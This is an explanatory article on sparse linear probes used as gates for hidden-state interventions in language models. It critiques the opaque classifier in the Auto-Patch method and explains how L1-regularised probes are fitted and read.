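# Sparse linear probes for identifying which hidden-state features trigger an intervention

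## Hidden states, interventions and the classifiers that trigger them

A sparse linear probe is a classifier that scores a neural network's internal state by adding up a small number of weighted features. Researchers use such probes on language models to find out which parts of the internal state carry particular information. A probe can also be used in methods that change a language model's internal state as it runs, but only where a classifier gives that state a high enough score. If the classifier is a kernel machine or another neural network, nobody can directly see which features trigger the change, whereas a sparse linear probe lists them with their weights in one short formula. Most of the difficulty is in working out how much that formula reveals about the language model itself.

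### Inside the model

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It has a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer computes a list of numbers for every token. This list is the token's *hidden state*, or activation, at that layer. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model that Jan, Tahory and colleagues edited in *Auto-Patching* (2025), the list has 4,096 entries. A ten-token question has ten hidden states at layer 8 and ten more at layer 15, so anyone reading or editing one has to specify both the layer and the token position.

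*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes the transformer, the design behind most current language models, as a kind of running sum. Each layer has two parts. An attention module fetches information from other token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the state at each position independently. Both parts add their output to the hidden state instead of overwriting it, so the state at layer 15 is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers up to that point have added. If an intervention changes the state at layer 8, the change is therefore available to every later layer, and attention can carry it to later tokens.

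The word *neuron* has two meanings in this literature. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses it for a unit inside an MLP, whereas *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) uses it for one coordinate of the hidden state. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which gives some reason to hope that a single unit represents a concept. No such function singles out individual coordinates of the hidden state, so a concept could just as well lie along a mixture of a thousand of them.

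Even MLP neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is *superposition*, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. If it is right, the natural units are directions, which researchers have to find.

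The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, a small separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few directions out of a large learned stock. It works in two steps:

encoder: z = ReLU(E·h + p)

decoder: ĥ = D·z + q

Here h is the hidden state, and E, D, p and q are learned in training. Each entry of z is a *latent*. To compute it, the encoder takes a weighted sum of all the coordinates of h, adds an offset, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative (this last operation is ReLU). The decoder then builds ĥ, an approximation of h, by adding up the columns of D, each multiplied by its latent. Column dᵢ is the direction for latent i. In the SAE of *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), h has 3,584 entries and z has 16,384, more than four times as many.

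Training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the size of the latents. The penalty pushes most latents to exactly zero for any given token, although h itself stays dense. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest latents. Either way, the reconstruction is imperfect, and the difference h − ĥ is called the reconstruction error. Training doesn't label the latents, so someone has to look at the texts on which a latent is most active and guess what they have in common.

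*Feature* also has more than one meaning. Barez and colleagues reserve it for a structure in the hidden state that both predicts a concept and causally affects how the concept shows up in the model's behaviour. In discussions of probes, it usually has a much weaker sense and means any input the probe can weight, whether a coordinate, a neuron or a latent. The weaker sense is the relevant one for interpreting a probe, and it implies nothing about what the model does with the feature.

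### Four ways to edit a hidden state

An intervention is a deliberate change to a hidden state while the model runs.

*Activation patching* replaces a hidden state with one taken from another run, layer or position. Jan and colleagues used it to try to improve a model's answers to two-step questions, such as who runs the company that created Alexa. They ran the model on the question once and saved the hidden states at layer 15. Then they ran it again and, at chosen token positions, replaced the layer-8 state with the saved layer-15 state. They hoped this would let the layers from 8 onwards use information that the first run had assembled only in later layers.

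*Steering* adds a fixed direction to the hidden state. To make a model less toxic, a researcher can average the hidden states over harmless examples and subtract the average over toxic ones to get a vector v. During generation, the hidden state h becomes h + αv, where the number α sets the strength.

The other two edits typically use a sparse autoencoder. *Scaling* multiplies a latent by a factor. If latent i has the value 2, scaling it by 0.5 reduces it to 1, which subtracts 1·dᵢ from the hidden state. A factor of 0 removes the latent's contribution, and a factor above 1 amplifies it. *Clamping* sets the latent to a chosen value regardless of its current value. Clamping the same latent from 2 to 5 adds 3·dᵢ. On a token where the latent is 0, scaling changes nothing, but clamping to 5 adds 5·dᵢ.

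Methods for editing SAE latents differ in how they treat the reconstruction error. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) scales latents in models that control robots and adds only the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions to the hidden state, so everything the SAE failed to capture stays in place. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) also leaves the error term unchanged when clamping. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a simpler procedure, in which the edited reconstruction replaces the hidden state. This drops the error, so the hidden state changes slightly even if the clamp value equals the latent's current value.

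### The gate

*Scaling Monosemanticity* applies its clamps to every input at every token position. A gated intervention is choosier. Its general form is

h′ = h + g(h)·Δ(h)

where Δ is the edit and g, the *gate*, is a number between 0 and 1 that a classifier or a rule computes from the hidden state. All four edits fit the formula:

| Intervention | Edit Δ(h) |
|---|---|
| Patching | replacement state − h |
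| Steering | αv |
| Scaling latent i by α | (α − 1)·zᵢ·dᵢ |
| Clamping latent i to c | (c − zᵢ)·dᵢ |

With g equal to 1 everywhere, the formula gives the ungated intervention. A *hard* gate takes only the values 0 and 1, so the edit happens in full or not at all. A *graded* gate can take any value in between. In steering, this changes the strength of the edit. In patching, it blends the two states, so at g = 0.3 the new state is 70 per cent the old one and 30 per cent the replacement. Fereidouni and colleagues describe steering methods of both kinds, one that compares a score with a threshold and another that uses a probe's output directly as the strength.

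A gate can read a different hidden state from the one the intervention changes. In the patching method of Jan and colleagues, the classifier reads layer 15 and the edit changes layer 8, so strictly the gate should be g(h₁₅) and the edit h₁₅ − h₈. A gate can also be very simple. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, includes a variant of clamping that raises a latent to its target value only if the latent is below it. This is a hard gate with a single feature and a single threshold, so it is clear what triggers it.

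### Linear probes and AUROC

Most gates need more than one feature. A *linear probe* computes a score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

where the x's are features of the hidden state (coordinates, neurons or latents), the w's are weights, and b is a constant. Training consists of choosing the weights and the constant so that the score predicts the labels on a set of examples as well as possible. To get a hard gate from it, let the gate be 1 whenever s exceeds a threshold. To get a graded one, pass s through the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1.

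A *dense* probe on the 4,096 coordinates of a LLaMA 2 hidden state has 4,096 weights and a constant. They are all open to inspection, but nobody can hold them in mind. A *sparse* probe has zero weight on all but a few features (Gurnee and colleagues cap the number at some chosen k). Suppose a sparse gate on SAE latents has come out as

s = 1.2·z₃₁₀ − 0.7·z₄₀₁₅ − 0.5

and fires when s is above zero. When latent 310 has the value 1 and latent 4015 is silent, the score is 0.7 and the gate fires. When both have the value 1, the score is 0 and it stays shut. So latent 310 pushes towards intervening and latent 4015 holds the intervention back, and a reader can work out from the formula what change in either would have reversed the decision. An opaque classifier offers nothing comparable. A kernel machine, for instance, typically scores a hidden state by its similarity to many stored training examples,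 and no feature has a weight of its own.

The common measure of how well a score separates two classes is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two positive cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three negative cases score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The positive case scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Fereidouni and colleagues also compute the AUROC for one neuron at a time, using the neuron's raw value as the score. An AUROC well below 0.5 is then as informative as one well above it, because it means the neuron's value tends to be lower when the concept is present.

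AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is useful for comparing probes without choosing a threshold. It is an incomplete measure of a hard gate, which needs one. A probe with a high AUROC can still fire on nearly everything if its threshold is badly placed.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose the hidden state at the end of the Alexa question encodes that the text is a question, that it concerns a company, and that the company is Amazon. The later layers may need only the part about Amazon to produce a name, while a gate reading the same hidden state may have learned to fire on the question mark.

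When the gate is a sparse linear probe, we can identify the features it reads without an experiment, because they are the ones with non-zero weights. For any particular token, each feature's contribution to the score is its weight multiplied by its value. These are facts about the classifier, and they don't depend on any layer of the language model after the one the gate reads.

**What information does the hidden state encode?** The usual method is to train a probe to predict some property and test it on fresh examples. If the probe succeeds without simply memorising, that is evidence that the information is present in a form the probe can extract. To check for memorisation, Barez and colleagues recommend also training the same probe on random labels and comparing the two accuracies. Failure is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form too complicated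 for a linear probe. A zero weight in a sparse probe does not show that a latent lacks the information either. If forty latents carry much the same information and the probe can use only three, the other thirty-seven will have zero weight.

To find out which features a model uses to produce its output, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes. Reading the state isn't enough, because it can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) sets a slightly stricter standard, under which changing the neurons should alter the model's prediction with respect to the attribute in question and nothing else. Amnesic probing is one intervention test. It removes the component of the hidden state h that lies along a probe's weight vector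 w, then runs the rest of the model. If performance drops, that is evidence that the model was using the removed information, or that the removal also damaged something else. If performance doesn't drop, the model may still have been using the information but have had a second copy elsewhere.

Running an intervention for every feature takes a lot of compute, so researchers often begin with *attribution*, a gradient-based estimate of how much an intervention would change the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) rank the same SAE latents twice. The gate-side ranking measures how closely a latent's direction lines up with a probe's weights, w·dᵢ. The model-side ranking measures how strongly the model's preference for answering "True" over "False" responds to a small change in the latent. They then test the rankings by removing latents from the hidden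 state.

The best direction for predicting may not be the best one for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. Steering methods commonly add the difference between the class averages to the hidden state. The standard linear classifier for two classes corrects that difference for the way features vary together within each class, then uses the result as its weights. After this correction, the two vectors can point in quite different directions.

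### Gates that learn from benefit

A gate for toxicity can learn from examples of toxic and harmless text. Jan and colleagues instead built their labels by experiment. They patched a question at one token position, ran the model, recorded the outcome, and repeated this at other positions. The result is roughly a *benefit label*, which records whether an intervention at that position improved the model's output.

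The label only roughly records whether a patch is beneficial, because the paper defines it in two ways. In the description of the method, a position is True if the patch raised the probability of the correct answer. In the description of the dataset, it is True if the patched model answered correctly. If the model already answers a question correctly without the patch, and the patch changes nothing, the first rule labels the position False and the second labels it True. Only the first rule compares the patched model with the unpatched one, which is necessary to tell whether the patch helped.

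A gate trained on benefit labels provides evidence about a fourth question, namely where this intervention tends to help. The answer depends on the particular edit, so patching from layer 12 instead of layer 15 may give the same token positions different labels. Each label records a real effect of the patch, but the probe only learns which features tend to be present where patching works. For example, if latent 310 were active on commas, and commas were common in the questions that patching fixes, the probe could give the latent a large weight even though suppressing it might not change whether the patch helps.

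## An opaque patching classifier and the case for a readable one

Auto-Patch, the patching method of Jan and colleagues, is a useful case for studying an opaque gate. They published enough figures to compare the gate's performance on test data with its behavior in use, and the two don't match.

The method grew out of earlier attempts to correct a model's answers to two-step questions by moving hidden states. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) took a hidden state from one run of a model and inserted it into another run. On a set of two-step factual questions, this gave 50 per cent correct answers, compared with 19.57 per cent for the plain model and 35.71 per cent for chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its intermediate steps. However, someone had to split each question into its two steps by hand.

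*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) did away with the splitting. Its method, back-patching, copies a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same token position of the same question. The method was tested with LLaMA 2 7B on 351 questions that the model got wrong even though it could answer each step separately. In 41 or 42 per cent of these cases, depending on the token position, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. Reaching that rate in practice would require choosing the right pair every time. The model has 32 layers, so there are several hundred pairs to try, and nobody knows which pair to trust without the correct answer. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching isn't a practical method unless someone can select the layers in advance.

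Jan and colleagues fixed the pair of layers and trained a classifier to choose the token positions instead.

### From single patches to a gate

Their questions came from MuSiQue, a collection of multi-step questions such as what award the author of *Missing Person* received. They patched and labelled the tokens of 1,024 questions one at a time, which gave 24,912 samples, or about 24 per question. Each sample pairs the 4,096 numbers in the layer-15 state with a yes/no benefit label, and 23 per cent of the labels are "yes".

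They then rescaled the samples' coordinates to a common spread and balanced the two classes, partly by generating artificial "yes" examples. They trained a support vector machine on the resulting data.

In use, the classifier scores the layer-15 state from the first run at every position, and the second run applies a patch at each position classified as "yes". The table gives the resulting solve rates as approximate numbers of questions out of 1,024.

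| Method | Solve rate | Questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B, no patching | 18.45% | 189 |
| Auto-Patch | 23.63 ± 0.7% (three runs) | 242 |
| Chain of thought | 27.44% | 281 |

Auto-Patch therefore solved about 53 more questions than the plain model, a bit more than half the improvement from chain of thought. The improvement is probably real, but it comes from the whole procedure, and the classifier may or may not have contributed to it.

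### Why this classifier has no weights to read

A support vector machine scores a new hidden state h by comparing it with stored training examples h₁, h₂, and so on:

f(h) = α₁k(h, h₁) + α₂k(h, h₂) + … + b

The function k, called the kernel, measures similarity. The α's are numbers fixed in training, positive for "yes" examples and negative for "no" examples.

With the simplest kernel, k(h, hᵢ) = h·hᵢ, the stored examples disappear from the formula. The sum equals (α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + …)·h, and the bracket is just a list of 4,096 weights, so the machine is a dense linear probe. Jan and colleagues used the radial basis function (RBF) kernel instead:

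k(h, hᵢ) = exp(−‖h − hᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Here σ sets how quickly similarity decreases with distance. In *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025) write this kernel as a product with one factor for each coordinate. Because the factors multiply, the effect of changing one coordinate depends on all the others, and the kernel can't be rearranged to give a separate weight for each feature.

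An example with two coordinates shows the problem. Suppose the machine has stored "yes" examples at (0, 0) and (2, 2) and "no" examples at (2, 0) and (0, 2), with α's of +1 and −1, b = 0 and 2σ² = 1. The score at (0, 0) is about 0.96. Raising the first coordinate to 2 lowers the score to −0.96, but when the second coordinate is 2, the same change raises the score from −0.96 to 0.96. The first coordinate strongly affects the score, but any single weight for it would have the wrong sign in half of these cases. The real gate has 4,096 coordinates, and its training set had almost 20,000 examples before balancing.

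### A gate that nearly always said yes

The classifier was right on 81 per cent of held-out samples, but one that always answered "no" would have scored about 76 per cent, because 3,808 of the 4,983 test samples had that label. Recall on positive samples was 0.45, so the classifier missed more than half of the positions where the label recommended a patch.

Even the five-point advantage may be overstated. Jan and colleagues don't state whether they kept all positions from the same question together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they didn't, a classifier that works by similarity could do well partly by recognising questions from training. The ambiguous labels may also inflate the advantage, because if "yes" means only that the patched model answered correctly, the classifier could gain accuracy by detecting easy questions.

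The gate output "yes" far more often in use than in testing. Its precision and recall imply that it did so on about 17 per cent of the test samples. When Jan and colleagues ran the full method, it output "yes" at all but one or two of the roughly 24 positions in each question. That is a patching rate of well over 90 per cent, and they don't explain the jump.

They plotted a histogram of the tokens at the unpatched positions and found that most were start-of-sentence symbols, unknown symbols or full stops. They take this to mean that the classifier learned the structure of the sentence. But the histogram can't establish that. The classifier's input is 4,096 numbers with no token names, and the histogram doesn't show which of those numbers distinguish a full stop from an ordinary word.

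A plausible candidate is a pair of coordinates in LLaMA 2 7B's hidden state, numbers 1415 and 2533. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that these take enormous values at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. They average about 2,557 and −1,507, whereas the median size of a coordinate is 0.2. The values appear at layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30, so they are present at layer 15, where the gate reads. *House of Cards* (2024) adds that when a start symbol comes first, the huge values appear there instead of at the first word, while the first full stop keeps its own. Each question therefore has one or two unusual tokens, much like the tokens the gate left alone. The unknown symbols, which seem to be padding in front of the question, match this pattern less well.

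This could also explain the jump from 17 per cent to nearly everything, though that is conjecture. Suppose the rescaling step was missing when the gate ran inside the full method. Ordinary hidden states, with most coordinates well below 1, would then sit close together near the centre of the rescaled training data and receive nearly the same score. A state with a coordinate in the thousands would be so far from every stored example that all the similarities would be practically zero, leaving only the constant b. The gate would therefore give one answer for almost all tokens and possibly a different one for the few with massive activations. Such a bug is hard to spot in a kernel machine, but with a sparse linear gate, anyone could print the weighted terms for a full stop and see that one was much larger than the rest.

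The classifier's opacity also makes it hard to interpret an experiment in which Jan and colleagues added the position number to its input. The results didn't change, and they concluded that the hidden state already contains positional information. They may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence, because the position number is only one of 4,097 terms in the RBF kernel's distance and might have made little difference even if it carried new information.

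### The missing controls

If the gate patches almost everything, the obvious comparison is with a method that patches everything without a classifier. The paper doesn't make this comparison.

When every position is patched, the model computes its layer-15 states, puts them back in at layer 8, and carries on. In effect, it runs the layers between 8 and 15 twice. This is closer to a fixed change in the model's architecture than to a selective intervention, and the benefit could come from the extra computation, which Jan and colleagues mention as one reason for their method's success.

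An always-patch control that solved around 23.6 per cent of the questions would suggest that the classifier added little or nothing. A much lower result would suggest that leaving those one or two tokens unpatched matters. The next comparison would then be with a hand-written rule that patches everything except start symbols, unknown symbols and full stops. The rule could replace the support vector machine if it did as well.

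Sparing the tokens with massive activations may make little difference. Those values hardly change between layers 8 and 15, so copying the later state over the earlier one would leave the two coordinates almost as they were. When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations in LLaMA 2 7B to their average values, mean accuracy on five benchmarks went from 68.95 to 68.94 per cent. Setting them to zero cut it to 36.75 per cent. But the other 4,094 coordinates could still matter, so this evidence doesn't replace the control.

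The paper claims that the learned gate beats a random one, but it gives no figures for the comparison and doesn't state how often the random gate patched. If the random gate patched half the positions, it would differ from the learned gate mainly in how much it patched. To test whether the *choice* of positions matters, the random gate would have to spare one or two positions per question, as the learned gate does. The difference might then be too small to detect, because with 1,024 questions the sampling error on a single solve rate is already about 1.3 percentage points.

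Even perfect labels would not capture how patches combine. Each label describes what happens when one position has its layer-15 state at layer 8 and every other position has its normal state, but in use about 22 positions change together. Attention mixes information across positions, so the effects need not add up. Suppose the second step of a question needs the company's name at one token and the relation "chief executive" at another, and both arrive too late. Patching either token alone might do nothing, so both positions would get the label "no", although patching them together would fix the answer. Two patches that each help alone can also interfere when combined.

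A question with 24 tokens has about 16.8 million possible sets of positions to patch, but the labels cover only the 24 sets that contain a single token. A gate could predict those labels perfectly and still choose a bad combination. Jan and colleagues recognise part of this in their discussion of future work, where they write that whether to patch one position depends heavily on the decisions at its neighbours. A sparse linear gate trained on the same labels would have the same defect, but its formula would at least show that it has no term for the neighbouring positions.

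### Rudin's argument for readable models

The best-known case against relying on opaque classifiers comes from outside language-model research. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) distinguishes an interpretable model, restricted in form so that people can follow it, from an explanation, which is a second model built to imitate an opaque one. She argues that for important decisions people should use interpretable models and stop producing explanations of opaque ones.

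Her main objection to explanations is that they can't be completely faithful. If an explanation matched the original model everywhere, it could replace the original. If it matches on 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong on the other 10 per cent, and a user generally can't tell which group a given case belongs to.

Close agreement isn't enough either, because the imitation may use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race had an effect, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal history, so a model containing race can imitate COMPAS fairly well even if COMPAS doesn't use race beyond those correlations. She prefers to call such results "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.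 The Auto-Patch histogram is such a summary, because it relates the gate's decisions to token names, which the gate never receives.

Rudin calls it a myth that opaque models are necessarily more accurate, though many people accept them for that reason. In Broward County, Florida, COMPAS, which has more than 130 factors, had error rates similar to those of a three-rule model based on age, sex and number of past offences. In her own work on failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved performance significantly.

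Rudin's argument applies only partly to a patching gate. Answering trivia questions isn't a high-stakes decision, but her argument also covers troubleshooting, which Auto-Patch clearly needed. Her claim about accuracy is harder to apply, because she makes it mainly for structured data with naturally meaningful features, such as a person's age. Coordinate 2071 of a hidden state has no such meaning. A gate with five weighted coordinates would be short but not understandable, and there is no general reason to expect it to match a kernel machine's accuracy. The choice of features therefore matters at least as much as their number, which is one motivation for building gates on SAE latents.

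The argument also shouldn't take for granted that a "readable" model is interpretable. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, cites Jacovi and Goldberg's point that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone verifies it.

### Can an explanation after the fact do the job?

One reply to Rudin is that Jan and colleagues could have kept their classifier and explained its decisions afterwards. The usual tool is SHAP, which is based on *Shapley values*. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that feature is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time. The values for all the features, plus a constant baseline, add up to the score.

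With 4,096 features, nobody can go through every subset. Kernel SHAP, which works for any classifier despite its name, instead fits a weighted linear model to the scores of feature subsets for one decision, as *RKHS-SHAP* (2021) describes. For RBF machines, Mohammadi and colleagues use the product form of the kernel to compute all the Shapley values exactly, in time that grows with the square of the number of features. In the larger benchmark in *QuadraSHAP* (2026), their method returned no result within 300 seconds for any of 100 texts with 5,000 features. The newer QuadraSHAP algorithm, which computes the values to a chosen precision, took between 1.5 and 24 seconds per text on an ordinary processor. The Auto-Patch gate has slightly fewer features, so by rough analogy a 24-token question might take between half a minute and ten minutes, which is short enough that computing time is no longer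 a good reason to leave this kind of gate unexplained.

The result would still differ from a list of weights. In the two-coordinate example, the score at (2, 0) is −0.96, and the method of Mohammadi and colleagues gives each coordinate a Shapley value of −0.48. At (2, 2), each gets +0.48. The first coordinate's attribution changes sign even though its value is 2 at both points. Both attributions are correct, but each applies to only one decision, and neither lets a reader predict the gate's next decision.

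Even an exact Shapley value depends on what it means for a feature to be absent. Mohammadi and colleagues replace the missing feature's factor in the kernel with 1. In an RBF kernel, a factor of 1 means a perfect match, so the absent coordinate counts as equal to that of every stored example at once, which no real hidden state could achieve. A common alternative, filling in the missing coordinate with values from other examples and averaging the scores, can give different Shapley values.

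Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, accepts much of this but thinks Rudin goes too far. He argues that science relies on simplified models that are false in known ways, and that an interpretable model is itself an imperfect approximation of the world. An explanation can therefore be useful if researchers state its limits and test its predictions. His main example is a study of type 2 diabetes, in which explanations of an image classifier drew attention to the distance between fat cells and the pancreas's hormone-producing islets. The researchers then measured that distance and checked the association statistically. Oh also reports a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that common attribution methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a neural network behaves, although methods designed for a specific task can do much better.

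On this view, Shapley values could be useful for generating hypotheses about the Auto-Patch gate. If coordinates 1415 and 2533 dominated the attributions at full stops, a researcher could set them to ordinary values and see whether the gate's output flipped. This would test whether the gate depends on them, but it would take considerably more work than reading two weights.

A more radical reply is that accuracy matters more than readability. Oh draws on the philosopher Juan Durán's *computational reliabilism*, which holds that people can be justified in trusting a process they don't understand if it has a good enough record of reliability. By this standard, an opaque gate is better than a readable one if it leads to more solved questions, which is hard to dispute if only correct answers matter. But the argument needs a record of reliability, and Auto-Patch doesn't provide one for its gate.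 The classifier beat a constant answer by five points on test data and then behaved quite differently in use. The higher solve rate is evidence in favour of patching, but without an always-patch control it can't be credited to the gate.

Jan and colleagues propose more complex classifiers that read neighbouring positions and other layers, and deep-learning models that could capture more complicated dependencies. Reading neighbouring positions would address a real weakness, provided the labels also came from patching several positions together. But Rudin suggests that anyone who introduces an opaque model should also report how accurate an interpretable one is. This would be easy for Auto-Patch, since the 24,912 labelled hidden states already exist. One could fit a sparse linear probe to them and compare its accuracy with 0.81. The loss of accuracy from sparsity varies from task to task, and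 nobody has reported it here. One could also study the existing gate by fitting a probe to the support vector machine's decisions, but that probe would only imitate the gate and, as Rudin objects, might rely on different features.

Neither sort of gate would explain why patching helps. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a faithful explanation of a reliable model explains only that model. It can suggest how the modelled phenomenon works, but confirming this takes other evidence. A patching gate models the language model's response to the patch, and researchers disagree about what causes that response. Biran and colleagues think the model often works out the first step too late, when the remaining layers no longer have the knowledge needed for the second, and that moving the state back to an earlier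 layer gives it access to the layers that do. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) argues instead that the early layers recall the later facts too weakly and that the patch makes this recall more likely. A gate with a large weight on a latent for company names would be compatible with both explanations.

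## How a sparse linear gate is fitted and read

Fitting a sparse linear gate takes little computation once the labelled hidden states exist. Most of the choices that determine what the formula means come earlier, when the researcher decides which examples to include and which numbers to give the probe as input.

### Preparing the data

A probe can only learn contrasts that its examples contain. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a probe for politicians. If the examples are all people's names, some of them politicians, the probe can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for political content in general, such as the name of a party. If the negative examples are random tokens instead, it can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for people in general, because few random tokens have anything to do with people.

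A patching gate trained only on trivia questions has the same problem. The latents that separate trivia from computer code hardly vary in the training data, so the probe gives them no weight and the gate can fire on code. All tokens from a question also need to be in the same data split (training, validation or test).

The next step is to choose the features, which can be hidden-state coordinates, neurons or SAE latents. Coordinates need no extra work, but there is little reason to expect a short list of them to suffice. Neurons are more promising. Gurnee and colleagues compared single neurons with random mixtures of neurons at detecting compound words, and the best neurons did better than the best mixtures. Latents are attractive because many come with a description, but SAE training doesn't use the probe's labels, so an SAE may not isolate the information a gate needs. In *Finding and using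 interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a study of a network trained on particle-detector data, a dense probe on 256 coordinates predicted one kind of measurement error with an AUROC of 0.925. No single latent passed the study's tests for the same property, although a combination of several might have done better.

A latent can also predict well without being easy to understand. *SPARC* (2025) fits one-latent probes to 432 image-classification tasks and warns that differences in the probes' loss don't necessarily reflect interpretability.

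If the gate decides separately for each token, each token is one example. For a gate that decides once per prompt, the researcher has to *pool* the tokens, usually by taking each feature's mean or maximum over the prompt. Pooling loses information. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a probe on averaged activations can't distinguish a neuron that responds to French from one that responds to French nouns. Pooling also changes the scale. A latent with the value 6 on one token of a 24-token prompt, and 0 elsewhere, has a maximum of 6 but a mean of 0.25. A gate trained on means would therefore give extreme scores if run on single tokens.

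The last step before fitting is to standardise the features, normally by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The penalties described below depend on the size of the weights, and a feature with large values needs a smaller weight to have the same effect as one with small values. Without standardising, the penalty would favour some features simply because their values are large.

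Latents need some care when they are standardized because they are mostly zero. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*, note that scaling such data keeps the zeros but subtracting the mean does not, so their software handles the subtraction inside the algorithm. Scaling also enlarges the values of rare latents. A latent that is 1 on one token in a thousand and 0 on the rest has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so scaling turns the 1 into about 32. A few chance coincidences between such a latent and the label can then be enough for the fit to include it in the formula.

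The gate has to scale the features in use the same way as in training, unless the researcher converts the formula to work on raw values by dividing each fitted weight by its feature's standard deviation and adjusting the constant. The two formulas are equivalent.

### Why L1 sets weights to exactly zero

Logistic regression chooses the weights and the constant to minimise the average loss

L(w, b) = (1/N) · Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ))

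Here N is the number of examples, sᵢ is the probe's score for example i, and yᵢ is +1 for a "yes" label and −1 for a "no". A "yes" example with a score of 3 adds 0.05 to the sum, and one with a score of −3 adds 3.05. On its own, this method gives nearly every feature some weight.

*L1-regularised* logistic regression adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights:

minimise L(w, b) + λ · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

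Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, d is the number of features, and the constant b is not penalised. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) introduced the penalty for ordinary linear regression and named the method the *lasso*. The older alternative, *ridge* regression, penalises the squares of the weights.

L1 produces exact zeros because a weight stays at 0 unless moving it would reduce the loss faster than it raises the penalty. Suppose that moving a weight away from 0 would reduce the loss at a rate of 0.1 per unit. With λ = 0.2, the penalty would rise at a rate of 0.2 per unit, so the total would increase and the weight stays at 0. The squared penalty has zero slope at 0, so a tiny weight adds almost nothing to the total, and any feature that is even slightly useful gets a nonzero weight.

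The arithmetic is simplest in linear regression with standardised, uncorrelated features. Ridge divides every unpenalised weight by the same number. The lasso moves every weight towards zero by the same amount, λ, and stops at zero:

| Weight without penalty | Ridge, λ = 0.2 | Lasso, λ = 0.2 | Elastic net, half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| −0.1 | −0.08 | 0 | 0 |

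Logistic regression has no such direct solution. The algorithm of Friedman and colleagues repeatedly approximates the loss with a weighted least-squares problem and applies this shift-and-stop step to one weight at a time until the weights stop changing.

Tibshirani also explains geometrically why the lasso sets some weights to zero. With two weights, limiting |w₁| + |w₂| confines the solution to a diamond with its corners on the axes. The sets of weights with equal loss form ellipses around the unpenalised solution, and the lasso solution is where the expanding ellipse first touches the diamond. This is often at a corner, where one of the weights is zero. The ridge limit is a circle, which has no corners, so ridge rarely sets a weight to exactly zero.

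The last column of the table shows the *elastic net*, which mixes the two penalties:

λ · [ρ · Σⱼ |wⱼ| + ½(1 − ρ) · Σⱼ wⱼ²]

The elastic net is the lasso when ρ = 1 and ridge when ρ = 0. The main reason to mix them is that features are often correlated. If two features are identical, ridge gives them equal weights, whereas the lasso does not determine how to split the weight between them, so its selection among correlated features can be unstable. The elastic net tends to keep such features together, which makes the list of selected features longer.

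Researchers usually fit the probe at many values of λ. Above a certain λ, every weight is zero and the gate makes the same decision for every token. As λ falls, features enter the formula. If the features are standardised, the first to enter is the one whose average differs most between the "yes" and "no" examples. Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation. They divide the training data into, say, five parts, fit the probe on four and test it on the fifth, taking each part in turn as the test set, and keep the λ with the best average result.

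L1 also shrinks the weights it keeps, as the table shows, so their size depends partly on λ. A common remedy is to use L1 only to choose the features, then fit an ordinary logistic regression on those features.

### Asking for exactly k features

L1 controls the length of the list only indirectly. A *k-sparse* probe sets a limit:

minimise L(w, b) with at most k non-zero weights

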